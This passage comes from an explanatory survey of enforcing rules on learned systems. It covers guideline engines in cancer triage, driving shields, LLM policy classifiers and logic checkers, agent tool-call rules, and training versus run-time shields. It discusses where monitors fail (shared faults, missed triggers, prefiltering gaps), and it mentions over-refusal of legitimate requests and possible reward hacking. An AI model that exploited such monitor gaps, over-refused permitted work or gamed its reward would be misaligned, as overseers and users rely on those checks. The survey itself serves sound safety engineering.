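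Dai and colleagues report no results for training-time constraint methods, although they acknowledge that heavier weights on rare groups, cost-sensitive training or penalties for breaking rules might reduce violations.

### The residual violation rate

A rule engine's compliance record usually counts only cases in which the engine knew that the rule applied. Let s be the share of trigger cases that the perception component detects, q the share of missed cases that end in a violation, and m the share of detected cases in which the rule layer fails. Among N trigger cases, (1 − s)N are missed and a share q of those go wrong. The other sN are detected and a share m of those go wrong. Dividing the sum by N gives

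residual violation rate = (1 − s)q + sm

Dai and colleagues audited 212 patients whose tumours had a POLE mutation or abnormal p53. EndoGov detected the trigger in 201 of them, so s is 94.8 percent. Of the 11 patients it missed, 6 still ended up in the right group because of other evidence and 5 did not, so q is about 45 percent. The rule layer made no errors on the 201, so m is zero. The residual violation rate is 0.052 × 0.45, or about 2.4 percent.

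The number of misses is uncertain because the researchers report elsewhere in the paper that laboratory results identified all 48 patients with a POLE mutation and all 158 with abnormal p53. That result and the count of misses probably rely on different reference labels.

The formula also shows where improvement helps most. Suppose a car's camera misses 7 percent of the pedestrians it approaches, the car breaks the rule in 90 percent of those cases, and the shield fails in 0.1 percent of the approaches where the camera detects the pedestrian. The residual rate is 6.4 percent. A perfect shield would lower it only to 6.3 percent, but a camera that missed 1 percent of pedestrians would lower it to 1.0 percent. The value of q also matters. Evidence other than the trigger saved six of EndoGov's eleven missed patients, but a car that has not detected a pedestrian seldom has another reason to brake.

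### The cases left out of the audit

The zero for m needs some correction. The audit left out 12 of the 224 trigger-exposed patients as borderline, and these 12 include the only two known failures of the rule layer. Both patients had abnormal p53, and the software wrongly applied the exception for stage IA tumours that have not grown into the muscle. The same two errors occurred with all three language models, as one would expect from a fault in fixed code. (Two errors among 224 patients make 0.89 percent, slightly less than the 0.93 percent in the paper.)

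If EndoGov detected the trigger in all 12 borderline cases, m becomes 2 out of 213, or 0.9 percent, and the residual violation rate becomes 7 out of 224, or 3.1 percent. The change is small in absolute terms, but borderline cases are the most important ones to include in an audit of the rule layer because a rule's wording is most likely to fail at its boundaries.

The researchers also applied EndoGov, without adjusting it, to 95 patients from a separate collection called CPTAC. Its accuracy was 84.2 percent. It assigned all 17 patients for whom a mandatory rule fired to the right group. But it assigned 15 of the 20 patients with abnormal p53 to the wrong group, because the software had mistaken their tumours for a type without a distinctive marker. The residual violation rate for the p53 rule was therefore 75 percent, even though the rule engine itself made no errors.

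These external results are also limited because, as Dai and colleagues concede, the "correct" risk groups for the CPTAC patients came from the same guidelines as EndoGov's rules. Agreement shows that the software implements those guidelines, but it cannot show that they lead to the right treatment. If the labels and a rule shared a mistake, such as a missing stage limit, the mistaken result would count as correct.

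Survival data offer a more independent check. Among 537 patients in the main group, the risk of death about doubled with each step up in predicted risk. This supports the four groups as a whole, but the analysis included only 90 deaths, so it provides little evidence about individual rules.

### False alarms and delay

A monitor that detects more triggers usually also raises more false alarms. EndoGov's audit found eight false triggers, and a wider count found twelve. Dai and colleagues report that all twelve patients were still assigned to the correct group, because the wrong molecular type happened to lead to the same answer. They warn against relying on such luck, because a false p53 finding in a patient with a low-risk tumour would lead to overtreatment.

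In a car, even a very low false-alarm rate per image can be too high. At ten images a second, one false alarm per 10,000 images means one about every 17 minutes. The monitor could wait for three suspicious images in a row before it brakes. Waiting removes most isolated errors, but it delays justified braking by 0.2 seconds, or 4 metres at 72 km/h. It also does not help with a shadow that looks like a pedestrian in every image.

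Winther and Fredriksen treat needless interventions as a problem of reliability instead of safety. For a plant that already has an independent safety function, they propose a separate monitor that returns control to the old controller before the safety function has to act, so the plant shuts down no more often than before. The developers must still show that the new components cannot interfere with the safety function. This distinction works for a chemical plant where a shutdown mainly costs money, but on a busy road, needless hard braking is itself a safety hazard.

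A check has to run fast enough for its use. EndoGov's mandatory rules run in milliseconds, but its other cases take about four seconds on average. That is fast enough for planning treatment but, as Dai and colleagues note, too slow for use during an operation. Ramnauth and colleagues point out that stacking several checks can add delay and annoy users, and that many of the checks are learned and make mistakes. For rules with short deadlines, developers can keep the urgent check in simple code and leave slower analysis to software that only advises.

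### When there is no safe fallback

Every run-time design needs an acceptable fallback when the model's action fails the check. Trains can stop, but an aircraft in flight cannot, and a ventilator that switches itself off may kill the patient. Even stopping a car is sometimes dangerous, for instance in a tunnel or on a level crossing.

The fallback may also have to start from a state that the learned model's actions produced. If the car is already too close to a pedestrian to stop in time, even a perfect brake controller cannot prevent a collision, so the Simplex monitor checks whether the trusted controller could still recover. Where no single fallback works everywhere, engineers can define several and have the monitor ensure that at least one is always available. For example, the monitor might let a car enter a stretch of road where it must not stop only if there is a clear hard shoulder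 ahead.

In medicine, the usual fallback is to refer the case to a person. Dai and colleagues simulated having EndoGov decide only cases with direct laboratory results and refer the rest. It decided about two thirds of the main group, with 98.6 percent accuracy. For the CPTAC patients, they simulated releasing only results where a mandatory rule had fired with full confidence. This sent all 15 errors to a doctor, but it required referring 82 percent of the patients.

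The model's own probability estimates were not useful for deciding which patients to refer for human review, because the model was overconfident. The source of a fact was a better guide to when referral was needed. EndoGov was 98.6 percent accurate with direct laboratory results and 85.2 percent accurate when it had to infer the molecular type from RNA. Three cancer specialists who reviewed 20 of its results also asked for RNA-based cases to be flagged more prominently for mandatory human review. A rule engine can treat a fact from a weak source as "unknown" and refer the patient.

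When EndoGov's rules conflict at equal priority, it assigns the higher risk group, on the grounds that overtreatment is better than missing a dangerous tumour. That may well be right, but radiotherapy and chemotherapy can do serious harm, so specialists should approve the default for each pair of conflicting outcomes, just as they approve the rules.

### Faults shared by model and monitor

A monitor that runs as a separate program can still share the failures of the system it checks. If the shield detects pedestrians with the same camera and the same network as the driving model, both miss the same people. EndoGov's validator has this weakness because it reads the same extracted facts and applies the same rules as the engine it checks. It intercepted all 26 deliberately inconsistent cases in a stress test, but it could not recover missed triggers and did not catch the two errors with the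 p53 exception.

Developers can give the monitor a different source of facts, such as a second sensor. Suppose the camera misses 7 percent of pedestrians and the second sensor misses 10 percent. If their misses are independent, both fail for only 0.7 percent of pedestrians. But heavy rain at night can affect both. If the second sensor misses half of the pedestrians the camera misses, both fail for 3.5 percent, five times as many, even though each sensor's own miss rate is unchanged. Engineers therefore have to measure the rate at which both fail together, and include the conditions in which both are likely to perform poorly.

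Language models used as checkers can make the same mistake if they share training data or prompts. He and Yu (2026), in *Semantic Quorum Assurance*, therefore used panels of different models to review changes to cloud-computing systems. The panels approved 0.3 percent of unsafe changes, compared with 18.5 percent for a single reviewer, but they added a median delay of 1.45 to 4.12 seconds, in which a car at 72 km/h travels 29 to 82 metres.

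For the pedestrian rule, an easier remedy is to make the monitor's condition simpler than the model's. A monitor that brakes for any solid object on a collision course does not need to recognise people, so it can avoid the learned classifier and its faults. The extra false alarms could be acceptable near a school, where traffic is slow and many objects in the road may be children, but probably not on a motorway. There the monitor would again need a component that can tell a pedestrian from a plastic bag.

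## Written policies for language models

Suppose a bank uses a language model to answer customers and has the rule "do not recommend a specific investment to anyone who has not completed the risk questionnaire". The shields and monitors that guard physical systems compare numbers or stored facts with a formula, which works for only part of this rule. The bank's database shows who has completed the questionnaire, but not whether "many people in your position hold an index fund" is a recommendation. That takes judgment, and because a chatbot sends too many messages for people to review, the judge is usually another language model.

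In EndoGov, most violations came from missed triggers. With a written policy, a checker can also recognise that a rule applies but misjudge whether it was violated. If it recognises 95 percent of the cases in which a rule applies and 95 percent of the violations among those, it catches about 90 percent of all violations.

It is also less clear what to judge, because a violation may depend on several messages rather than a single action. Ramnauth and colleagues give the example of a mental-health assistant instructed to recommend professional help when a user seems at risk of self-harm. The assistant may fail to do so when the signs build up over several messages, none of which is alarming by itself.

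### Training the policy into the model

Rule-based rewards, which OpenAI introduced in 2024, break a policy into short statements about a reply, such as "the reply refuses the request" or "the reply lectures the user". A grader model estimates how likely each statement is to be true, and a weighted sum of the estimates becomes part of the reward in reinforcement learning.

Deliberative alignment, also from 2024, trains a reasoning model (one that writes out intermediate steps before it answers) on the policy itself. A model produces reasoning and answers with the policy in its prompt. Developers then remove the policy and train on the good examples, so that the model learns to recall the relevant clauses. OpenAI writes in *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) that this significantly improved on its earlier safety training. Both methods produce soft constraints.

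A model trained this way can get a perfect score on a test of simple requests and still give many unsafe replies in longer conversations. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) includes the company's own results for gpt-oss-120b, a chat model that anyone can download. On a standard set of requests for help with non-violent wrongdoing, graders found no unsafe replies. On a newer set of longer conversations, which resemble real use more closely, 31 percent of the replies in that category were unsafe. In the newer set's other categories, the share ranged from 3 to 18 percent. OpenAI made the newer set difficult on purpose, so these are not rates for everyday use, and later models may do better.

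The measure also counts only unsafe replies, so a model that refused every request would get full marks. Ramnauth and colleagues describe refusal of legitimate requests as a persistent problem with this kind of training. Developers therefore need a second test set, made up of requests the model should answer.

Later training can weaken a policy a model has already learned. OpenAI trained gpt-oss-120b further to make a content classifier, then tested the classifier as a chat model, although OpenAI advises against using it that way. The share of safe replies fell from 95.0 to 86.4 percent in conversations about self-harm intent, but rose from 88.8 to 92.5 percent in conversations about personal data. A hospital that fine-tunes a model on its own records should therefore retest every policy, including those unrelated to the new data.

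Developers can also write the rule into the prompt, which requires no training. In another of OpenAI's tests, the prompt prohibited the model from outputting a certain phrase, and a user then tried to obtain it. The larger gpt-oss model obeyed the prompt in 91 percent of cases and the smaller one in 79 percent. A few lines of code that search each reply for the phrase would catch it every time, but few written policies are that easy to check.

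### A classifier that reads the policy

A conventional safety classifier never sees the policy. Its developers label thousands of texts as acceptable or unacceptable, and training infers the boundary from them. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, released in October 2025, takes the policy as an input:

1. The developer writes a policy in ordinary language.
2. At run time, software gives the model the policy and a text to classify, which can be a user's message, a reply or a whole conversation.
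3. The model writes out its reasoning and then a label.
4. The developer's software decides what to do with the label, for example to block the reply or send it to a person.

According to *Policy-as-logic for robust reasoning over rules* (2026), the dominant approach to judging text against written criteria is to include the policy in the prompt.

In OpenAI's internal test, the model received several policies at once and earned a point only if it labelled a text correctly under all of them. The larger version scored 46.3 percent and the smaller 43.6 percent, compared with 32.5 and 32.1 percent for the chat models they were built from. OpenAI does not report how many policies there were. If the errors were independent, 46.3 percent would mean about 86 percent accuracy on each policy with five policies, or about 93 percent with ten.

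The larger version had F1 scores of 82.9 and 79.3 percent on two public collections. F1 combines the share of alarms that are justified with the share of violations found, so a bank could not work out from it how many harmless replies the classifier would block. The bank would have to measure false alarms and misses separately on its own conversations.

OpenAI has seen classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labelled examples outperform gpt-oss-safeguard, its policy-reading model, and suggests that training one may be worthwhile for more complex risks. gpt-oss-safeguard makes most sense when a policy is new, changes often or has few labelled examples.

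Reasoning about every message is also slow and takes a lot of computing power. OpenAI uses a similar internal tool, Safety Reasoner, and reports that safety reasoning took up to 16 percent of total computing power in some recent launches. To reduce this, it first runs small, fast classifiers that select the messages to examine, so Safety Reasoner cannot catch anything the classifiers miss.

OpenAI also sometimes shows the user a reply while the check is still running. A chat service can withdraw an offensive message a few seconds later, but an irreversible action, such as a payment that a bank may not be able to recall, has to wait for the check.

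*LPG* (2026), a paper on faster classifiers of this kind, found that reasoning models were more than ten times slower than models that give a verdict directly, but the direct models were brittle. Reordering the same policies changed the accuracy of one of them, DynaGuard, by up to 7.4 percentage points. An editor who rearranges a policy document without changing its meaning could therefore change what the classifier blocks.

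### Translating the policy into logic

A solver makes no such errors, because the order of its rules does not affect the result. But it needs formulas, so both the policy and each reply must be translated into them. Amazon Web Services (AWS) has sold a service that does this since August 2025. An, Bayless and colleagues explain how it works in *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*. Nearly all of them work at AWS, and they produced the results themselves.

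Before use, a language model divides the policy document into passages and translates each into variables and rules. Software merges variables that mean the same thing, and experts can then inspect the rules and run test cases. At run time, the service checks a question and its answer in three steps:

1. Three language models separately translate the exchange into a premise (the facts of the case) and a conclusion (the claim in the answer).
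2. The solver compares the translations. By default, the service continues only if all three agree in meaning.
3. The solver tests whether the policy and the premise together imply the conclusion. If they do, the answer is valid. If they imply the opposite, it is invalid. If they allow both, the answer lacks a condition, and the solver gives one example in which it is true and one in which it is false.

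In one example, the solver exposed an error in the translation of an airline's refund policy into rules. A customer who was denied boarding asked about a refund, and the chatbot answered that they were eligible. The solver reported that the question's premise contradicted the translated policy, because one rule denied refunds to anyone who did not travel on a flight that operated, and another granted them to anyone denied boarding. The original document listed denied boarding as an exception in a later section, but the translation had turned the general statement and its exception into two equal rules. An expert could then correct the first rule.

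For their main test, the researchers took questions about policy documents and altered some of the correct answers, for instance by removing a condition. They ran each of the 563 examples three times. The table compares the AWS service with several alternatives.

| Method | Wrong answers approved | Correct answers approved |
|---|---|---|
| AWS service, three translations must agree | 1.8% | 14.9% |
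| AWS service, one translation | 4.8% | 28.0% |
| Three language-model judges that must agree | 5.4% | 32.4% |
| One language-model judge with extended reasoning | 8.8% | 55.0% |
| SelfCheckGPT, which looks for inconsistency between repeated answers | 21.1% | 86.3% |
| LINC, another solver-based method | 0.2% | 6.6% |

The service approved few wrong answers, but it also held back 85 percent of the correct ones. With a single translation, its results were close to those of three judges without a solver, so much of its strictness seems to come from requiring three translations to agree.

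An and colleagues emphasise a different figure, a "soundness" of 99.4 percent. This is the share of all 1,689 decisions, including those about correct answers, that were not wrong approvals, so a checker that approved nothing would score 100 percent. Of the 179 answers the service approved, 10 were wrong, or about one in 18. That share would be lower for a chatbot that makes fewer mistakes, since a third of the answers in this test were wrong by design.

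AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025) advertises "mathematically rigorous guarantees" that replies follow the business rules. That description fits only the solver's step, because language models produce the translations that come before it.

Hou, Erata and two colleagues (2026), three of whom work at AWS, measured this weak step in *Stratified Consistency Distillation for Natural Language Formalization*. They asked fairly small language models to translate sentences from a logic benchmark and used a solver to check whether each result was equivalent to the reference formula. The best of the unmodified models succeeded at the first attempt in 42.7 percent of cases. Training a smaller model on a larger model's translations raised its first-attempt success rate from 15.6 to 44.1 percent. Given ten attempts, the trained model produced at least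 one correct formula in 55.2 percent of cases, but a live system would have no reference formula to identify which of the ten to use. Larger models probably translate better, though more slowly. The small model took about 4 seconds, and Claude Sonnet 3.7, a much larger model from early 2025, took about 17.

Experts can improve the translation of the policy. After they spent several person-hours on the airline's rules, the service approved 20 of 44 correct answers, up from 11, and none of 18 wrong answers, down from two. With only 18 wrong answers, a checker that approved 15 percent of wrong answers would still have about a one in twenty chance of approving none. The experts had also seen some of the test questions while they worked. A large document could take considerable effort, since 274 pages produced 1,467 rules.

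The chatbot can use the solver's examples to revise a rejected answer. With policies from six businesses, three rounds of revision raised the share of answers that the service approved from 9 to 46 percent. However, the same service checked the revised answers, and every further attempt gives a wrong answer another chance to pass. Each check also takes 5 to 15 seconds on average, so three more rounds could keep a customer waiting for close to a minute.

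AWS's *Integrate Automated Reasoning checks in your application* states that the service only returns findings and does not block replies; the customer's application decides what to do with the findings. The service therefore enforces a policy only if the application withholds every answer the service has not approved.

Logic also cannot remove vagueness from a policy. *PL-Guard* (2026) translates policies into rules that combine facts such as "the user's request is harmful" and "the model refused". The combination is exact, but a model still has to estimate whether the request was harmful. *interwhen* (2026) has a language model write a formal specification of each rule, a program that checks the rule, and a proof that the program matches the specification. As with the proofs for traffic rules, a person still has to compare the specification with the policy.

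### Rules on an agent's tool calls

An agent is a language model that can act by calling tools, which are software functions such as "transfer money" or "delete file". A tool call has named fields, such as the recipient and the amount, so a program can check it without interpreting prose. Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, use this in a small language for rules. Each rule names an event, a list of conditions and a response. Their example for a payment assistant has the following parts:

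- Event: the agent is about to make a transfer.
- Condition: the recipient is not a verified family member.
- Response: ask the user to confirm.

AgentSpec intercepts the call before it runs and checks the conditions. If all are true, it carries out the response, which can also be to stop the agent, run a fixed alternative action or have the model reconsider. Only the last option depends on a language model's judgement.

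The researchers tested the rules on a simulated household robot by giving it hazardous tasks, such as pouring water onto a laptop, in ten categories. The robot completed up to 79 percent of the tasks in a category without the rules and none in any category with them. Its success on safe tasks also fell, from 58.6 to 54.3 percent.

The paper reports that AgentSpec intercepted over 90 percent of unsafe executions by an agent that writes and runs programs. Its results table lists 422 programs that the agent tried to run after a risky instruction, and the rules flagged 333 of them, or 79 percent. The researchers found that the 58 programs in two of the categories did not contain the requested flaw, and excluding them raises the share to 91 percent. Most of the remaining misses were programs that leak information through side effects such as timing, where the rules flagged only 3 of 25. The researchers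 also judged 58 of the 333 flagged programs harmless and let them run, so about one alarm in six was false.

The rules were written from descriptions of the same kinds of risk that appear in the tests, so these results show only that the rules work for hazards somebody foresaw.

Evaluating the conditions took 1 to 3 milliseconds, while the agents took 10 to 25 seconds per task. The delay is much longer if the system responds by asking a person.

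When OpenAI's o1 model wrote the rules instead, they were less precise. Its rule to prevent unsafe pouring banned all pouring, so the robot could no longer water a plant. Its rule against heating unsuitable objects on a stove missed a kettle full of wine. For driving, its rules prevented violations in five of eight scenarios, while the handwritten rules did so in all eight. Model-written rules need the same expert review as handwritten ones.

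### A dose limit and "unsafe advice"

Suppose a hospital's AI assistant can prepare prescriptions through a tool with fields for the drug, the dose and the interval between doses. The hospital allows at most 400 mg of a certain drug a day (an invented figure). The assistant proposes 150 mg every 8 hours. Before the tool runs, a rule computes the daily dose as 150 × 24/8 = 450 mg, blocks the prescription and refers it to a pharmacist. The arithmetic is exact and gives the same result however persuasive the assistant's explanation for the dose.

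The check still depends on correct facts. The rule has to add up all active prescriptions, because if another doctor has already prescribed 200 mg a day, a new prescription for 300 mg breaks the limit even though it looks acceptable on its own. If the limit is 5 mg per kilogram of body weight, a 70 kg patient may receive 350 mg, but the rule would allow 770 mg if somebody entered the weight in pounds, as 154. If no weight is on record, the rule should refer the case.

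The rule also covers only what passes through the tool. If the assistant writes "take two tablets every six hours" in a chat, the rule does not apply. A checker could extract the dose from the sentence, but it would need to know the strength of the tablets and could misread the sentence. It is safer to have the assistant request the dose through a tool and let ordinary software insert the approved number into the message.

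The rule "Do not give unsafe advice" cannot be handled in this way, because no field records whether advice is safe. "You can wait until Monday to see a doctor" is reasonable advice for a mild rash but may be fatal for chest pain. Whether it is safe depends on what the patient has said, what they have left out and what a competent clinician would conclude. Ramnauth and colleagues give "avoid medical advice" as an example of a requirement that is hard to turn into criteria that software can check reliably.

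The hospital can move the exact parts of the policy into code, such as dose limits, recorded allergies, or a fixed emergency message whenever a patient ticks "chest pain" on a form. For the rest, it needs a measurable target, as SMIRK's developers did for pedestrian detection. Clinicians could label several thousand conversations, and the hospital could then measure how many unsafe replies a classifier misses and how many safe ones it blocks. Even a good result would be an error rate, whereas the hospital can test the dose-limit code against every boundary value.

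### When the policy changes

Written policies change more often than rules based on physics, such as those for braking. The methods differ in how much work a policy change requires and how much delay they add to each check.

| Method | Work after a change | Delay per check |
|---|---|---|
| Policy trained into the model | New examples or grading, training, full retest | None |
| Purpose-trained classifier | New labels, training, retest | Short |
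| Classifier that reads the policy | Edit the text, retest | Much longer if the model reasons |
| Policy translated into logic | Edit or retranslate the rules, expert review, retest | 5–15 seconds for the AWS service |
| Rule on tool calls | Edit the rule, test it | 1–3 milliseconds in AgentSpec's tests, plus any human review |

If the hospital lowers its limit from 400 to 300 mg a day, an engineer can change one number in the tool rule and test it within minutes. Rewording the text that a classifier reads is just as quick, and OpenAI reports that it can update its policies this way faster than it could retrain a classifier. But even the order of policies can affect the verdicts, so the hospital should rerun its labelled conversations after each edit. A new requirement such as "patients with kidney problems need a lower dose" takes longer to add to the tool rule, because someone must first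 decide which laboratory value counts as a kidney problem.

A model trained on the old limit will keep proposing 400 mg until its developers retrain it or put the new limit in its prompt. The tool rule will block those prescriptions, but this makes extra work for the pharmacists. It is more dangerous for two checks to follow different versions of the policy. If the hospital updates the tool rule but not the classifier's text, the assistant can no longer prescribe 350 mg, but it can still tell a patient in a chat that 350 mg is within the limit. The record that links each rule to its source should therefore list every place where the hospital implements the rule.

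## Choosing between training, run time and both

Developers can apply a rule during training, at run time or both, but each additional stage means more work when the rule changes. Most published comparisons are little help with this choice because they vary several things at once. For example, Dai and colleagues compared EndoGov's rule engine with models not trained on the rules. A few experiments keep the rule fixed and vary only the stage at which it is applied.

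### One projection layer, added early or late

*Πnet* (Grontas, Terpin and colleagues, 2025), the iterative projection layer for convex limits mentioned earlier, represents the permitted region as the overlap of two simpler sets, such as the points that satisfy some equations and the points within some bounds. The layer can project onto each set with a short formula, so it alternates between them until it is close to the nearest point in the overlap. After a fixed number of rounds, the equations hold exactly and the bounds hold approximately.

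Two networks were trained on optimisation problems with 100 unknowns, 50 equations and 50 upper limits, one with the layer in place and the other with soft penalties for breaking the limits. The second network was given the layer only for the test. Constraint violation was the same for both because their outputs passed through the same layer.

The network that learned with the layer gave better answers. Suboptimality measures how far an answer's objective value exceeds a conventional solver's, as a share of the solver's value. After about 8 seconds of training, it averaged 0.2 percent (0.00216) for this network and 2.2 percent (0.02178) for the other. With 50 seconds of training, the first network's average fell to 0.07 percent (0.0007). Neither longer training nor more tuning improved the other network's average.

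Grontas and colleagues explain the gap with an example in which a single output can be at most x. Without this limit, the best output is x + 2. If x is 10, a network trained without the limit learns to output 12, and the layer moves this to 10, the nearest permitted value. But the best permitted output is x − 2, or 8, because the loss has a second minimum there. A network trained through the layer can find 8, since its loss is calculated from the corrected output. It may still get stuck at raw outputs above 10, because small changes there don't affect the loss, as with other projection layers.

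If the loss had only one low point, at 12, then 10 would be the best permitted answer, and adding the layer after training would still give it. With two or more outputs, projection added after training can give a poor answer even when the loss has only one low point. In the earlier wet-road example, the raw output was 4 m/s² of braking and 3 of cornering, and the two could add up to at most 5. Plain projection gives (3, 2). Suppose the task counts squared braking errors nine times as heavily as squared cornering errors. The loss is then 9 × 1 + 1 = 10, while the best permitted answer, (3.8, 1.2), has a loss of 3.6. A network trained through the layer can learn to output (4.8, 2.2), which the layer turns into that answer.

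For some tasks, training without the limit fails altogether. Grontas and colleagues describe a problem in which the cost keeps falling as the output grows, so an unconstrained network's output grows without bound. A car rewarded only for speed would have the same difficulty.

### Late corrections to a sequence of actions

Πnet's test scores each answer separately, but driving involves a series of decisions that depend on one another. Suppose a driving model was trained in a simulator where the car could brake at 8 m/s². At 20 m/s (72 km/h) the car needs 25 metres to stop, so the model learned to start braking 25 metres before an obstacle. Engineers then add a limit of 5 m/s² to protect the brakes. The limiter works as intended, but the car now needs 40 metres to stop and hits the obstacle at about 44 km/h. If the limit had applied during training, the model could have learned to brake earlier.

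Shields that developers add after training have a similar weakness. *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that most intervene only when the model is about to take an unsafe action, and the safe action they force may be poor for the task. Wang and colleagues note that the mismatch between what a network proposes and what the system does matters most when large corrections are frequent.

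### Training inside a shield

*Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski et al., 2022) compared three kinds of shield that also act during training. One replaces an unsafe action with a random safe one, another projects it to the nearest safe one, and the third, called masking, lets the model choose only from safe actions. The tasks were to balance a pendulum and hold a simulated drone steady. The researchers used five learning algorithms, repeated each run with ten random seeds, and gave every shield the same set of safe states.

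No shielded model left that set, but the unshielded models sometimes did, even after their performance had stopped improving. The shielded models also did better early in training and learned at least as fast, probably in part because they had fewer actions to explore. On the drone task, replacement earned higher average rewards than projection or masking. Krasowski and colleagues advise against projection unless a team already has the necessary equations, because small rounding errors sometimes left their solver without a permitted answer.

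*Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a similar pattern on a grid with pools of lava. The shield blocked moves whose risk exceeded 1 in 100 in one version and 1 in 1,000 in another. Models trained with either shield reached high rewards early and had few accidents. The unshielded model also ended with a reasonable reward, but kept falling into the lava throughout training.

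*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves that a model trained inside a safety filter, or shield, can eventually perform as well as one trained with the safety constraints in mind. This addresses many researchers' worry that a shield limits what a model can learn. However, the proof describes performance after unlimited training, so a model with limited training may fall short of it. The filter's design also matters. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) warns that a badly designed shield can make a model too conservative, because the model never experiences some of the possible states.

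### Telling the model about corrections

A model learns little about a rule if a shield corrects its actions without signalling the correction. One cause is that the shield replaces many unsafe actions with the same safe one, so they all earn the same reward. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) calls this action aliasing. In the wet-road example, (4, 3) and (5, 4) both become (3, 2).

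Developers can treat the projection as part of the environment, so that the model receives only the results of the corrected action, or build it into the model and compute gradients through it. Markgraf and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, the best achievable performance is the same either way. In their experiments, aliasing did more harm when the projection was part of the model. The usual remedy is to add a penalty proportional to the size of the correction. The correction is 1.4 for (4, 3) and 2.8 for (5, 4). With a suitable penalty, the built-in version matched or beat the environment version in a range of tasks.

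Krasowski and colleagues also found that penalising corrections gave the highest rewards and the fewest interventions, for both replacement and projection. Even a constant penalty helped. They caution that in other tasks such a penalty might need careful tuning or lead to reward hacking.

### Removing the shield after training

A shield that prevents every accident during training may leave the model unable to behave safely without it. *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance* (Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues, 2022) tested this by training 880 models to balance a pendulum or dock a simulated spacecraft, then running them with the shield on and off.

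In the docking task, the craft has to come within 20 metres of another craft at no more than 0.2 m/s. The rule is a speed limit that falls as the craft gets closer. If the craft is about to exceed the limit, the shield hands control to a backup controller. The table gives averages for docking in two dimensions with one learning algorithm, PPO, and one type of shield.

| During training | Docked, shield on | Interventions per run | Docked, shield off | Steps in violation per run, shield off |
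|---|---|---|---|---|
| No shield or penalty | 59.6% | 269 | 47.4% | 132 |
| Penalty for violations | 67.2% | 1.0 | 68.3% | 1.1 |
| Shield | 85.3% | 242 | 83.2% | 155 |
| Shield and penalty for interventions | 88.2% | 1.1 | 89.2% | 1.2 |
| Shield, learning from corrected actions | 0% | 371 | 0% | 18 |

The models that trained with a shield and no penalty still docked well when the shield was removed, but they broke the speed limit in two thirds of their steps, slightly more often than models that had trained without any form of the rule. They had learned to dock quickly but not to slow down. Training with a penalty nearly eliminated violations, whether or not the models also trained with a shield. Each row covers only ten trained models, so a difference of 20 percentage points in docking could be partly luck, but the difference between 1 and 155 violations is far too large to be explained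 that way.

Dependence was easier to see with another shield, which simulates the backup controller to decide when to intervene. When the researchers switched this shield off, the docking rate fell from 92 to 34 percent for models trained without a penalty and from 73 to 46 percent for models trained with one. In the three-dimensional version of the task, models trained with a penalty did as well without the shield (92 percent) as with it (89 percent). Hamilton and colleagues conclude that models "sometimes" come to depend on a shield, partly by chance, and that a penalty makes this less likely.

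The worst results came from recording the shield's corrected action as if the model had chosen it. This breaks PPO's assumption that its training data come from the current model. Pendulum models trained this way with PPO kept the pendulum within its limits for all 200 steps with the shield on, but for only 65 steps on average with it off.

*Learning When to Act* (2026) disabled both the shield and its penalty for models that also decide how long to wait between control updates. Longer waits reduce communication. The average wait fell from 0.385 to 0.266 seconds for a pendulum, from 0.308 to 0.167 for a pole balanced on a cart and from 0.281 to 0.222 for a drone. The paper credits the shield with shaping what the model learns. However, the experiment cannot separate the shield's effect from the penalty's because it disabled both together, and the docking results suggest the penalty may have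 mattered more.

In another variant, the waiting time was fixed and the pendulum's shield intervened in 80.6 percent of steps, so the fallback controller chose most of the actions. A system like this may never break the rule, and only a count of interventions would reveal the problem.

### The case for training alone

Training is the only option when software cannot check the requirement at run time, as with "recognise pedestrians reliably". To detect that the model had missed a pedestrian, a shield would itself have to recognise the pedestrian. Training also adds no delay, needs no fallback and causes no unnecessary interventions.

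Hamilton and colleagues found that training with a penalty and no shield was consistently among the best methods when they tested the finished models without a shield. They recommend a shield in training mainly when violations during training are unacceptable, for instance because the model learns on real equipment. They also tried to reproduce earlier studies that favoured safe-learning methods and found unfair comparisons. In some, only the ordinary models had to handle a wide range of starting positions. Correcting such differences removed almost all of the reported advantage.

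Training with a penalty alone still leaves some violations. In the docking table, models trained this way exceeded the speed limit in about one step in 660. That rate might be acceptable for a rule about thruster wear, but probably not for one that prevents collisions. It also comes from the simulator in which the models trained, and could be higher in unfamiliar conditions.

### The case for run time alone

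A separate run-time check is much more practical when the rules change every few months, or when developers cannot retrain the model because they bought it from a supplier or reach it only through an online service. Winther and Fredriksen's argument for safety bags also applies in these cases, since the safety evidence stays valid when somebody replaces the model. If the model was trained without a shield, it also cannot have learned to rely on one.

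Run-time enforcement alone works best when the rule fully determines the answer. If a guideline requires a low-risk classification for a certain mutation, software can replace a wrong answer with the right one without reducing accuracy. A speed limit only narrows the choice, and the best permitted speed still depends on the task. When a run-time shield was added to docking models trained without the rule, it intervened in 60 percent of steps, and the models docked in only 60 percent of runs.

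The shield also has to work every time, because the model will not follow the rule by itself. If the shield fails to detect the trigger, or someone switches it off for maintenance, nothing else enforces the rule.

### The case for both

The earlier formula for the residual violation rate shows what training adds to a shield. Suppose a shield detects 99 percent of the cases in which a rule applies and handles all of those correctly. The residual rate is then 1 percent multiplied by q, the share of missed cases in which the model breaks the rule. If training has reduced q to 5 percent, the residual rate is 0.05 percent. If the model has learned to rely on the shield to enforce the rule and q is 67 percent, the residual rate is 0.67 percent, about thirteen times as high. Training helps here only if the model can respond to something the shield missed. If both rely on the same faulty detection,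 q will be high however the model is trained.

Training can also make the shield less disruptive. Among the docking models that trained with a shield, the penalty cut interventions from 242 to about one per run. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) trains robots to play a competitive game inside a safety filter and keeps the same filter after training. The paper describes using the same filter in both phases as critical, because the robots experience its corrections during training and learn tactics that avoid them. The filter relies on a learned estimate of which actions are safe, so it offers weaker assurance than a shield with a proof.

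If engineers tighten the filter after training, it will correct the model's outputs in ways that did not occur during training. They should therefore retest the whole system, and perhaps retrain the model.

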